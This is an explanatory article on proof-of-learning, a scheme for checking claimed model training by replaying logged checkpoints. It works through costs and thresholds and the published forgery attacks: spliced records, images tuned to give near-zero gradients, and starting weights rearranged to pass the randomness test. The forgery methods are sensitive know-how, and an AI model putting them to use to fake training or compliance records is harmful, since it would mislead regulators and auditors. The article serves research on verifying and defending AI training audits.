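# Proof-of-learning: checking that claimed AI training took place, and how the proofs are forged

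## What a proof of training is meant to show

A proof-of-learning is a record of how someone trained a machine-learning model, detailed enough for an outsider to repeat parts of the training and compare the results. The prover is the party that trained the model and makes a claim about the training, and the verifier checks that claim. The prover hands over a training transcript, which contains copies of the model saved at intervals (checkpoints), the training data in the order it was used, the code and the settings. If the verifier doubts some stretch of the training, it loads the checkpoint at the start of that stretch, repeats the training from there by following the transcript, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

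*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for settling disputes over who owns a model and for checking training done on other people's computers. Other researchers soon found ways to forge the proofs. Since then, the method has also interested people who want regulators, or states that distrust each other, to be able to check which models an AI developer trained and on what data.

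A record of training is needed because a finished model is a long list of numbers that doesn't show what data or computing produced it. Testers can learn something by questioning the model, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a developer can hide a model's capabilities from them. An auditor who knows the training data has a better idea of where to look for those capabilities.

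### One step of training

The numbers in question are the model's weights, also called parameters. They determine what output the model gives for an input. Training begins from random weights and changes them little by little so as to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the outputs lie from the desired ones. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent. At each step the computer draws a small random batch of training examples, computes the average loss on them, and works out the gradient, which gives for every weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up. Then it moves every weight a little the other way:

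Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · gₜ

Here Wₜ is the set of all weights after t steps, gₜ is the gradient on the current batch, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step changes the weight to 0.48. An epoch is one full pass through the data, and a run of E epochs with S steps each has E × S steps.

To repeat a step, a verifier needs everything on the right-hand side of the formula: the weights before the step, the batch, the learning rate, and the code that computes the gradient. Developers of large models mostly use refinements of the plain rule, such as the Adam optimizer, which keeps a running average of each weight's past gradients and another of their squares. A checkpoint must include these averages, called the optimizer state, for the verifier to repeat the next step exactly. The verifier also needs the random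 seed, the number that determines the software's "random" choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *OVIG* (2026), a recent scheme for checking outsourced training, adds the numerical configuration to the list. Chips differ in how they round and in what order they add, so the weights from two honest runs on different hardware drift slightly apart even when everything else is the same.

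Spot checks are possible because the next weights in the formula depend only on the current state and the current batch. A verifier can start from a checkpoint in the middle of the run and ignore what came before.

### How much computing a run takes

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave the rule of thumb that the field still uses: training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. So

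training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

*CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, explains the factor of 6. When the model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more, because the computer needs gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale, uses the same count.

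The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers this formula for reporting their compute. In one worked example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. In another, a model with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 1.7 times the compute for a model less than a sixth of the size. Anyone who holds the weights can count the parameters but not the training tokens, so a claim about compute is largely a claim about data.

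The formula is an approximation. The European Commission recommends it for some large "dense" transformers, the kind of language model that uses every weight for every token, and accepts estimates within 30 percent. It also allows an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. The 6 in the formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the operation by which a transformer relates the tokens of a text to one another. Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer, so the formula gives too low a figure for models trained on very long texts.

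### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Several of the schemes depend on fixing a record before anyone checks it. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify an exact file, but it can't show that two files are similar. Two sets of weights that differ only in the last digit of one weight have hashes as different as those of two separate models.

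A prover can commit to a file by publishing its hash. The file can stay secret, and when the prover reveals it later, anyone can recompute the hash to check that it is the same file. The prover mixes in a secret random number before hashing so that outsiders cannot confirm a guess about the contents. Jia and colleagues require such a commitment for private training data. Without it, a cheating prover could submit a made-up sequence of checkpoints first and then invent data to fit them. Some cryptographic schemes also begin with a commitment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes one in which the developer commits to both the dataset and the weights, then proves that training on the dataset produces the weights. The proof is necessary because a commitment shows only that a record has not changed since a certain day, and a prover can commit to a forged record.

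A Merkle tree extends the commitment to a long list. The prover hashes each item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single string, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the prover to the whole list. To show later that a checkpoint was on the list, the prover supplies it along with one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, and the verifier recomputes the root. For a list of 1,024 checkpoints, the prover supplies ten hashes, and the other 1,023 checkpoints stay private.

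### Completeness and soundness

A check is complete if it accepts honest provers and sound if it rejects dishonest ones. Both terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, and *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) describes how the two requirements apply when a user has someone else do the machine learning. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a verifier can be perfectly complete by accepting everything or perfectly sound by rejecting everything.

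Jia and colleagues ask for roughly this pair, which they call "correctness" and "security". Choi and colleagues state it with explicit error rates. The verifier must accept an honest transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are both below one half. The randomness comes from the hardware and from the verifier's choice of what to check. If δ₁ were one in a hundred, a regulator who examined 300 honest training runs would wrongly reject about three of them, and each error could lead one rival state to accuse another of cheating.

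Honest re-runs do not match exactly, so the verifier has to allow some distance between the recorded weights and the reproduced ones. A larger allowance protects honest provers from being rejected but makes forgery easier. How large is too large depends on who the forger is, so a claim of soundness means little unless it specifies the forger.

### Three claims and their cheaters

One use of a proof of training is to settle who owns a model. If a company's weights leak, the thief may also claim to have trained the model, but only the real owner has a record of how the weights came about. Jia and colleagues have the owner encrypt this record for the verifier, sign it and publish it with a timestamp, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have had it first. They contrast this with watermarking, an older defence by other researchers, in which the owner trains the model to give identifying answers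 to certain inputs. Unlike keeping a record, watermarking interferes with training, and thieves can sometimes remove the watermark.

A thief who forges a training history gains a model without paying to train it. Jia and colleagues therefore require that the expected cost of forging be at least the expected cost of training, not that forgery be impossible. A thief who must spend that much might as well train a model honestly. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) keeps to the same standard when it attacks the scheme, defining a spoof as a proof that passes verification and costs less than honest training.

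Proof-of-learning takes its name and reasoning from proof-of-work. As Jia and colleagues recount, Dwork and Naor introduced proof-of-work to protect email and network services from floods of requests by requiring anyone who wants service to first solve a puzzle that takes computing time. Bitcoin uses a related scheme, in which miners try one number after another until the hash of a block of transactions begins with enough zeros. This takes an enormous number of attempts, but the result can be confirmed by computing a single hash.

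Proof-of-work answers are much easier to check than to find, but re-running a gradient step takes about as much compute as running it the first time, so a verifier who re-runs steps can save compute only by re-running few of them. In the standard proof-of-work protocol, the verifier also sets a fresh puzzle, so the prover cannot have prepared the answer, whereas a proof of training concerns a model that already exists and that the cheater may already hold. Jia and colleagues rely on gradient descent being hard to run backwards, much as proof of work relies on a hash function that nobody can invert. Fang and colleagues call this analogy a hypothesis. Some blockchain designers nevertheless want to replace the wasted puzzle-solving with training. In *SEDULity* (2025), each verifier repeats randomly chosen stages of a training task and compares hashes of the resulting weights. An honest prover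 passes only if the repeated stages produce exactly the same weights, to the last bit.

A second claim comes from a provider hired to train a model, who says the work was done as ordered. Jia and colleagues considered an owner who spreads training over many machines in a cloud. *OVIG* describes a current version with a model owner, an untrusted provider and a committee of auditors. The obvious way to cheat is to bill for a thousand training steps and perform a hundred. Like the thief, this provider profits only if faking the proof costs less than doing the training. A saboteur who wants to slip corrupted updates into the model may not care about the cost, and faulty hardware can do the same damage without anyone intending it. The owner has a large advantage here because the data, code and training procedure are known before the work starts, so the provider cannot invent a convenient dataset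 afterwards.

The remaining claim is compliance. A developer states which data and how much compute went into a model, and a government or treaty partner wants to verify this. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out this use, both for governments enforcing domestic rules and for countries checking on each other. The auditor may want to know the total quantity of data, or whether it included particular material, such as texts on how to exploit software flaws. Choi and colleagues call a protocol for this purpose a proof-of-training-data. They regard it as strictly harder than proof-of-learning, because anyone who knows the true dataset can work out the compute from its size, but proof of the compute does not identify the dataset.

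A firm that trained on forbidden data, or a state that broke an agreement, already has its model and wants a proof that the training was legitimate. It may be willing to spend twice the cost of honest training on an acceptable forgery if that avoids a ban. A protocol that only makes forging as expensive as training would fail against such a cheater, so Choi and colleagues ask for soundness against every cheater whose computations are feasible, though they say their own tests are not proven to achieve this. They do assume that the cheater lies only when detection is unlikely, so a good chance of being caught may be enough to deter. It is hard to say how far that assumption holds for a government. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for methods that work even against states determined to conceal violations. They also want models, data and code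 to stay confidential, whereas Choi and colleagues assume a verifier whom the developer trusts with all of them.

Ownership and compliance also require different bounds on the amount of computing. An owner needs to establish a lower bound by showing that it used at least as much as training the model takes, and any extra is harmless. A developer under a compute limit needs to show that it used no more than it declared. Proof-of-work cannot establish this upper bound, since a valid Bitcoin block is evidence that the miner computed a great many hashes, but not that it stopped there. A transcript of a training run cannot establish it either, because every step in the transcript may be genuine while a second run goes on elsewhere. For that reason, Baker and colleagues treat checking the declared uses of computing and ruling out undeclared ones as separate tasks.

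## The original protocol: logging checkpoints and re-running some steps

In Jia and colleagues' protocol, the prover runs its usual training code and only adds a log, whereas the cryptographic schemes available at the time required changes to the training algorithm.

### What the prover records

The log has four parts, labelled W, I, H and A. W is the series of checkpoints. I is a list of the index numbers of the training examples in each batch, so that the verifier can rebuild the batch. H holds a hash of each batch, which ties the index numbers to particular data. A, for auxiliary information, is everything else needed to repeat a step: the learning rate, the optimizer, the loss function and the model's architecture.

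The prover draws the starting weights at random and logs the distribution they came from. At the beginning of each epoch, the prover shuffles the data into batches. At each step, it updates the weights and logs the batch's index numbers, its hash and the current settings. It also saves the weights every k steps, where k is the checkpointing interval, which divides the record into segments of k steps.

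When training ends, the prover encrypts the record with the verifier's public key, signs it, and publishes either the record or just the signature, with a timestamp.

If the training data are private, the prover publishes their hashes and withholds the data until somebody challenges the claim. Jia and colleagues call this lazy verification. The prover must store the dataset for as long as a dispute might arise. The published algorithm hashes each batch, but the code that Jia and colleagues released computes a single hash of the whole dataset, so the verifier needs the complete dataset to confirm even one batch.

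### What the verifier checks

Verification goes like this:

1. The verifier checks the signature, decrypts the record and tests whether the starting weights look like a fresh random draw. If the prover started from an existing model, the verifier asks for that model's own proof.
2. For each epoch, it computes the distance between every checkpoint and the next, and ranks these updates by size.
3. It takes the Q largest updates of the epoch. For each one it loads the earlier checkpoint, obtains the batches, compares them with their hashes and trains for k steps with the recorded settings.
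4. It measures the distance between the weights it has reached and the next checkpoint in the record. If this reproduction error exceeds the tolerance threshold δ in even one segment, it rejects the proof.

The verifier has to choose δ in advance, setting it above the error of honest re-runs and below the distance between two models trained by different parties on the same data with the same architecture. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a plain-language account of the method, puts δ at about a hundredth of that distance. The original paper also suggests using the average size of a few gradient updates. That seems generous, because a verifier who tolerates errors as large as an ordinary update will have trouble telling a small update from none.

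Ranking the updates by size saves the verifier work. Honest updates tend to be small, since a large step overshoots the point where the loss is lowest, while a forger who skips some of the training usually has to make a large jump somewhere. Jia and colleagues found that replaying the largest one or two updates per epoch was enough to detect the forgeries they tried.

However, the prover declares the training settings, and Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) concede in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* that the protocol cannot check whether these settings are correct. If the record gives an absurd learning rate, the verifier trains with that rate. The researchers also insist that the verifier, not the prover, should choose the checkpoint interval k. This is awkward in an ownership dispute, because the prover has to save the checkpoints during training, perhaps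 years before anyone contests the model. A court or standards body would have to announce the interval beforehand, along with the public key for encrypting the records.

### Storage and computing costs

With E epochs of S steps each, and |W| as the size of one checkpoint, the costs are

storage = (E × S / k) × |W|

steps to replay = E × Q × k.

A replayed step costs as much as a training step, so the verifier's share of the original computing is Q × k / S.

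Jia and colleagues tested the protocol on ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, for 200 epochs of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps in all. The network has about 270,000 weights, according to Fang and colleagues, so a checkpoint takes about 1.08 megabytes at 4 bytes per weight.

Suppose k is 12, a value from one of Jia and colleagues' experiments, and Q is 5, the value Fang and colleagues used when they attacked the scheme. The prover stores 78,000 / 12 = 6,500 checkpoints, which take about 7 GB. The released code also saves the optimizer state, which for this network's optimizer is one extra number per weight, so the log comes to roughly 14 GB. Jia and colleagues suggest storing each weight in 2 bytes instead of 4, which halves the space for the weights and adds little error. The verifier replays 200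 × 5 × 12 = 12,000 steps, or 15 percent of the run.

With a larger k, the prover stores fewer checkpoints but the verifier has to recompute more steps for each update it checks. The table shows the calculation for the same network if the verifier replays only the largest update of each epoch (Q = 1).

| Interval k | Checkpoints | Storage, weights only | Steps replayed | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
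| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.3% |
| 12 | 6,500 | 7 GB | 2,400 | 3% |
| 100 | 780 | 0.8 GB | 20,000 | 26% |
| 390 | 200 | 0.2 GB | 78,000 | 100% |

Storage multiplied by the share of the run that the verifier repeats equals E × Q × |W| in every row, so halving one doubles the other. Jia and colleagues note that many developers already save a checkpoint every epoch, and that this is often enough for the replayed weights to stay close to the recorded ones. A prover who saves at that interval could make a proof with no extra storage. But each epoch would then contain only one segment, so a verifier who checks one segment per epoch would repeat the entire training run.

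Their list of properties for a good proof includes a size that ideally stays constant however long training lasts. This protocol doesn't have that property, because the record grows in proportion to the number of steps. They considered storing hashes of the weights in a Merkle tree instead of the weights themselves, but a replay never reproduces the recorded weights exactly, so its hash would not match.

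A lazy verifier doesn't need all the data at once, and the expected amount is

|D| × [1 − (1 − Q × k / S)^E],

where |D| is the size of the dataset. The bracket is the chance that a given example turns up in at least one of the replayed segments. With k = 12 and Q = 5, that chance is 15 percent in any one epoch, but over 200 epochs it is practically 100 percent. So the verifier replays 15 percent of the steps and still ends up seeing every image. In a run that passes through its data only once, the verifier would see 15 percent of the data. Jia and colleagues count this disclosure as a limitation. They suggest that the prover and verifier could use multi-party computation, a family of methods by which parties compute a result jointly without showing each other their inputs, at the price of more computing.

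Logging and verification would be much more demanding for a large language model. If a model has a trillion parameters and is trained with the Adam optimizer, each checkpoint must hold the weight and Adam's two running averages for every parameter, or 12 bytes per parameter if each number takes 4. One checkpoint would therefore take about 12 TB, some 1,700 times the whole 7 GB log for ResNet-20, and 6,500 of them would take 78,000 TB. These figures are calculated, not measured. A developer could save checkpoints less often, but the verifier would then have to replay longer segments, on a machine big enough to train a trillion-parameter model. The rule of checking Q updates per epoch also makes little sense if there is only one epoch, because with k = 12 and Q = 5 the verifier would replay just 60 steps of the entire run.

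More checks also raise the chance of rejecting an honest prover. Jia and colleagues calculate the chance of acceptance by multiplying the chances that each replayed segment passes, which treats the segments as independent. With Q = 5 and 200 epochs, the verifier replays 1,000 segments. If each honest segment passed with a probability of 99.9 percent, an honest prover would be accepted only 37 percent of the time. To accept 99 percent of honest provers, the verifier needs a threshold loose enough that an honest segment fails no more than about once in 100,000 replays.

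### Testing the starting weights

Without a check on where training started, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and record those steps faithfully. Every segment would pass, and the thief could claim that the starting model was a random initialization that happened to be excellent.

The verifier therefore tests the first checkpoint. Standard recipes draw each layer's starting weights from a normal or uniform distribution centred on zero, with a spread that depends on the layer's size. The prover must name a recipe from a public list, so that a thief cannot invent one to suit the stolen weights. The verifier then applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each layer. For every possible value, the test compares the share of the layer's weights below it with the share the recipe predicts, and finds the largest gap. It then computes a p-value, the probability that weights drawn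 from the recipe would produce a gap at least as large. The verifier rejects the proof if any layer's p-value falls below a chosen level.

Jia and colleagues measured how much training a model can undergo before it fails the test. At a significance level of 0.01, ResNet-20 failed after 7 steps on average, when its accuracy was 10.5 percent. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10 percent. ResNet-50, a larger network trained on a version of the task with 100 classes, failed after one step, with an accuracy of 1.1 percent. A model with any useful training would therefore fail easily.

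A level of 0.01 per layer would reject too many honest provers in practice, though. With 20 independent layers, the probability that an honest prover has at least one p-value below 0.01 by chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Jia and colleagues recommend a correction for multiple tests only if the layers' starting weights are not independent of one another, but independent layers need it as well. A level of 0.0005 per layer would lower the rate of false rejections to about 1 percent. The correction should barely weaken the test, because in their experiments the smallest p-value dropped almost to zero within a few steps.

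A deeper weakness is that the test checks only how the values in a layer are distributed, not which weight has which value. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) exploited this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* by arranging freshly drawn numbers to resemble the stolen model.

### Models that start from other models

Many developers continue training an existing model on new data instead of starting from random weights, because this is faster and often gives better results. Such a prover would fail the test of starting weights, so Jia and colleagues let it submit a proof for the earlier model instead. That model may itself have started from another trained model, which then needs its own proof, and so on back to a model that started from random weights. The verifier keeps a list of the proofs it has accepted, so it only has to check each earlier model once.

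This chain of proofs stops a thief who fine-tunes stolen weights. The record of the fine-tuning is genuine, but it starts from weights for which the thief has no proof.

The chances of acceptance multiply along the chain. If a verifier accepts each honest proof 99 percent of the time, a model with nine ancestors passes with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that very long chains may not work for this reason. Also, if one developer in the chain kept no log, or won't share it, everyone downstream lacks a complete proof.

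### Four kinds of spoof

Jia and colleagues assume that the forger knows the architecture and settings and has the final weights and the entire training dataset, which it may alter. They also assume that it doesn't know the owner's starting weights, random seeds or batch order, and cannot recover the rounding noise of the owner's hardware.

They call a proof valid if real training steps connect its checkpoints. The verifier replays only some segments and allows some error, so an invalid proof may pass. With this in mind they distinguish four kinds of spoof:

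- A retraining-based spoof is an exact copy of the owner's record, which the forger has to reconstruct.
- A stochastic spoof is a different record that is nevertheless valid, with real training steps leading to the stolen weights by another route.
- A structurally correct spoof has the right format and passes verification, but is invalid.
- A distillation-based spoof is a valid record for a slightly changed model that performs as well as the stolen one.

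A forger can always train the model again from scratch. Jia and colleagues call this an honest spoof because it saves no computation, and they count a spoof as dishonest only if it takes less computation than the original training. Their security claim is that none of the four kinds of spoof can be produced with less computation than the original training. They argue that a forger can produce a sequence of checkpoints in only two ways, by training forwards from some starting point or by working backwards from the stolen weights.

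### Training forwards to the stolen weights

One forward method that takes little compute is to join two genuine training records. The forger fine-tunes the stolen model for one epoch, briefly trains another model from random weights, and puts the second record before the first. The combined record starts from properly random weights and ends with a good model, and every update in it is real except the jump where the two records meet.

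A verifier who replayed 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have only a 1 in 390 chance of hitting the jump. But when Jia and colleagues tried the forgery on both of their networks, the jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, far larger than any honest update. A verifier who replays just the largest update in each epoch will therefore find it. Jia and colleagues concede that a forger who knows how many of the largest updates will be replayed can keep the jump from being checked by adding that many even larger updates, made by real training at an extreme learning rate.

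The forger might instead steer training towards the stolen weights by adding a term to the loss that penalises distance from them. The verifier would need that term to replay the steps, and the term contains the stolen weights, which are neither a random draw nor the product of an earlier proof. The forger can't use gradient-based optimization to hide the penalty's effect in altered training data, because the penalty doesn't depend on the data and its gradient with respect to the data is therefore zero. Jia and colleagues also tried search methods that don't use gradients, but these needed far more evaluations than training does.

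### Training backwards from the stolen weights

The argument about working backwards starts from noise. With a noise term z for the effects of hardware and low-level software, a training step becomes

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · gₜ + zₜ.

Jia and colleagues assume that the noise at each step has the same distribution and is independent of the noise at other steps. Each step therefore adds the same amount of entropy, which is the information needed to identify which of the possible outcomes occurred. The entropy of a run grows in proportion to its length, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. If the noise had two equally likely values per step, a run of 78,000 steps could take 2⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰ paths.

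A forger therefore has practically no chance of recreating the owner's exact record, even with the right seeds and data. The verifier replays short segments because an honest replay of the whole run would also diverge from that record. Fang and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original paper, later called the assumption about the noise an oversimplification because the size of the error changes during training.

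To go back one step, the forger has to find weights Wₜ₋₁ from which a training step leads to the known weights Wₜ. Leaving out the noise, it must solve

Wₜ₋₁ − η · g(Wₜ₋₁) − Wₜ = 0.

The unknown Wₜ₋₁ also appears inside the gradient g, and for a deep network no known formula isolates it. The forger has to guess a value, compute the gradient there, see how far the left-hand side is from zero and improve the guess. Each guess takes one gradient computation, which is about as much work as a training step. Even a correct first guess needs that computation to confirm it, so going back T steps takes at least as much computation as T steps of training. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, it took at least ten times as much. The poster for their paper therefore lists this method under honest spoofs.

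A forger could try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps backwards. Jia and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, by undoing 50 steps at various learning rates and repeating the experiment 35 times. Above a learning rate of 0.0001, the error grew quickly after a few steps, and training forwards again no longer reproduced the recorded weights. Inverting 50 steps of the two larger networks also left errors well above those of an honest replay.

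The forger must also arrive at starting weights that look randomly drawn. Jia and colleagues trained their networks for 50 steps and then reversed all 50, which should have brought the weights back to a random draw. The resulting weights failed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, with a smallest p-value of around 10⁻²⁸ for ResNet-20.

### What the cost argument leaves open

The argument shows only that a forger who inverts training one step at a time by numerical guessing, and who produces as many steps as the owner did, needs at least as much computation as the owner. Jia and colleagues conjecture more generally that inversion by such methods always takes at least as much computation as training. Their case against shorter backward runs rests on experiments with small networks.

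Their entropy result for the backward direction doesn't show that stochastic spoofing is hard. They prove that going backwards has at least as much entropy as going forwards, and more if several earlier sets of weights could have led to the same later ones. This makes it hopeless to recover the owner's actual path, but the forger of a stochastic spoof needs only some path that ends at the stolen weights. Having more such paths doesn't make one harder to find, and might make it easier. According to Fang and colleagues, whether knowing the final weights lets someone find a valid path with less computation than training is still an open problem in learning theory.

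The bigger omission is structurally correct spoofs. The lower bound on a forger's computation assumes that the forger must find real training steps, but a spoof of this kind only has to pass the verifier's checks. The forger can make up a list of weights between a plausible start and the stolen model, then look for data and settings with which each segment replays to within the threshold. Because the made-up weights don't come from training in either direction, the computation needed to run training forwards or backwards sets no minimum for the forgery. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Jia and colleagues had not proved their general claim about how much computation a forgery needs, and built their forgeries this way.

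## Forging a training history for weights already in hand

Zhang and colleagues forged training histories for stolen weights in three ways, all of which work only if the forger can alter the training data. A verifier replays a segment using the data supplied with the record, and if the dataset is private, the verifier has no other copy to compare it with.

The technique comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a model misclassify them. To make one, an attacker works out how each pixel affects the model's output and changes the pixels accordingly. Zhang and colleagues instead change the pixels to control the gradient, and therefore the training step the images produce.

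### One jump to the stolen weights

Attack 1 begins with honest training. The forger draws random weights, trains them for far fewer steps than the owner did, and logs everything. The last step then has to land on the stolen weights W_T. The forger takes an ordinary batch X, adds noise R to its images and adjusts the noise to minimise

d(W − η · g(X + R), W_T) + d(R, 0),

where W is the forger's own model before the last step, g is the gradient and d is a distance. The first term measures how far from the stolen weights the step lands, and the second keeps the noise small. Once the step lands within the tolerance threshold δ, the forger stops. The jump is large, so a verifier who replays the largest updates will check it, but the replay will reproduce it.

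Fang and colleagues could not get this optimization to converge. They suggest that the forger has too little freedom, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, while an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000 components that can take any value. That comparison counts only one image, and a batch of 128 has about 393,000 pixel values, more than the network has weights. For ResNet-20, then, the count alone doesn't rule out the attack.

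The length of the jump may be a bigger obstacle. Fang and colleagues found that two independently trained copies of ResNet-20 end up about 71 apart in Euclidean distance. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single step that long needs a gradient of length 710. Zhang and colleagues measured gradients on CIFAR-10 with an average squared length of 61, or a length of about 8, before tuning any images.

Fang and colleagues also write that nobody had evaluated Attack 1, perhaps because they had an earlier version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, who report a test of the attack but call it a strawman. The test expresses the largest reproduction error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. On CIFAR-10, this error was 0.28 for the forgery and 0.03 for an honest record. The forgery took 4,591 seconds to produce and the honest record took 4,607, so forging saved almost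 no time. A verifier with a reasonably tight threshold would also reject the forgery.

### Many checkpoints close together

Attack 2 removes the jump. The forger draws a straight line from some starting weights to the stolen ones and places checkpoints along it, each less than δ from the next. The forger then tunes the data so that the model learns almost nothing from it. When the verifier loads a checkpoint and trains on this data, the weights barely move, so they are still within δ of the next checkpoint and the segment passes. If the starting weights and the stolen ones were 50 apart and δ were 5, eleven segments would be enough.

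The forger now only has to minimise

d(g(X + R), 0) + d(R, 0),

which asks for a small gradient and not for one particular gradient. This is much easier, because images that the model classifies correctly and confidently have a low loss and a small gradient, and lowering a loss is what gradient methods are good at. In Zhang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, ten rounds of tuning cut the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared length of the gradient from 61 to 0.12. The changes to the images are invisible to the eye.

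A shorter line needs fewer checkpoints, so the forger also looks for starting weights close to the stolen ones. These must still pass the verifier's Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for a random draw. The forger draws one random number per weight, then puts the largest where the largest stolen weight is, the second largest where the second largest is, and so on. If the stolen weights are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1, and the random numbers are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.05, the forged starting weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.05. This arrangement minimizes the Euclidean distance to the stolen weights. The forged weights pass the test because their order doesn't affect the result.

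The arrangement gives the starting weights exactly the same rank order as the final ones, which honest training would not preserve. A verifier could test for that match. A forger could respond by shuffling the starting weights a little, but this would lengthen the line between them and the final weights.

Attack 3 saves work by tuning all k batches of a segment together, as if the weights stood still for k steps. They don't quite, and Zhang and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most

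η² · α · β · (k − 1)(k − 2) / 2,

apart from the small error that the tuning itself leaves. Here α is an upper limit on the length of the gradient and β on how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. They measured averages of 0.03 for α and 0.025 for β. With a learning rate of 0.1 and k = 100, the formula gives about 0.04. A threshold of a tenth of the distance between independent models would be about 7 for ResNet-20, so the forger could easily afford this. The averages are not upper limits, however, so the figure is an estimate and not a guarantee.

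### How well the forgeries worked

Zhang and colleagues tested Attacks 2 and 3 on three image-recognition networks with a checkpoint every 100 steps. They counted a forgery as successful if it had smaller reproduction errors than an honest record and took less time to make. With too few forged steps, the gaps between checkpoints are too wide, and with too many, tuning the data takes longer than training. The table gives the numbers of forged steps between these limits.

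| Network and data | Honest steps | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes of ImageNet | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a verifier cannot catch the forger by demanding a minimum number of steps, because a forged history can be about as long as a real one. That holds for Attack 3 on the ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the longest workable forgery has less than a tenth as many steps as the honest training, so a verifier who knew how long such networks usually train would have reason to be suspicious.

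Zhang and colleagues also tried to anticipate other checks. A verifier might test the accuracy of the intermediate models, so they added larger perturbations to the early checkpoints, which made accuracy rise over the forged history much as it does in honest training. A verifier with both parties' datasets might notice that one was a slightly altered copy of the other. To avoid this, they split CIFAR-10 in half, trained the honest model on one half and forged its history with the other. The attacks still worked, so a forger can use other suitable data instead of the owner's. The forgeries also took less time than honest training, even when the forger had the weakest of four graphics cards and the owner had the strongest.

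How much computation a forgery saves is less certain. Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations for each step of Attack 2: one for the step itself and three for each of ten rounds of tuning. By that count, the attack takes less computation than 78,000 steps of training if it has fewer than 2,516 steps. But tuning an image to change a gradient requires the derivative of a derivative, which took more than 20 times as long as an ordinary gradient when Fang and colleagues timed the released code. They estimate that each round takes as much computation as 43 forward passes (computations of the model's output), while a normal training step takes about 3. With ten rounds per step, the forgery would take as much computation as training at about 540 steps, fewer than the 1,000 that the attack needs on CIFAR-10. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' own timings, in which forgeries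 of up to 4,000 steps took less time than training.

### The dispute over the settings

Several of the protocol's inventors replied to the attack in a blog post. In it, Fang and colleagues pointed out that even the honest records in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had reproduction errors about a tenth the size of those in the original paper. They could get errors that small only by training and verifying on the same machine, and they suspected that Zhang and colleagues had done this. That would mean the forger has access to the verifier's hardware, which they considered a very strong assumption. But a second machine might not have stopped the forgery. The error in a record from Attack 2 comes mostly from the gaps between checkpoints, which are the same on any hardware. Verifying on a different machine also makes honest errors larger, so the verifier has to allow a larger δ, which helps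 the forger.

Their other objection concerns the checkpoint interval, k, which the verifier is supposed to choose. Fang and colleagues found that the attack failed on CIFAR-100 when k was 10 instead of 100. When k is small, errors from honest training build up over fewer steps, so the verifier can use a smaller threshold, δ, and the forger needs gradients closer to zero. They explain in their later paper that such gradients are hard to get because deep-learning software adds small constants to some calculations for numerical stability, so even an image that the model classifies perfectly produces some gradient. They describe the CIFAR-100 experiment with k = 100 and a threshold of 0.1 as a weakened version of the protocol, since a model may be "10% different" after 100 steps and still pass.

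The objection is fair about who sets the parameters, but the original paper suggested that one checkpoint per epoch, or k = 390, would often be enough. Zhang and colleagues chose the more demanding k = 100, so a verifier who followed the published advice would have used a looser check than the one they defeated. Shorter intervals also make the log larger.

It isn't clear exactly where Attack 2 stops working. Fang and colleagues write that it doesn't converge on CIFAR-100 if k and δ are both ten times smaller, but in another experiment in the same paper, their own version of the attack stayed under a threshold of 0.008 on both datasets. They agree with Zhang and colleagues that the protocol can be forged. They also found that declaring a learning rate close to zero keeps the weights still with less computation, and that this works with any data.

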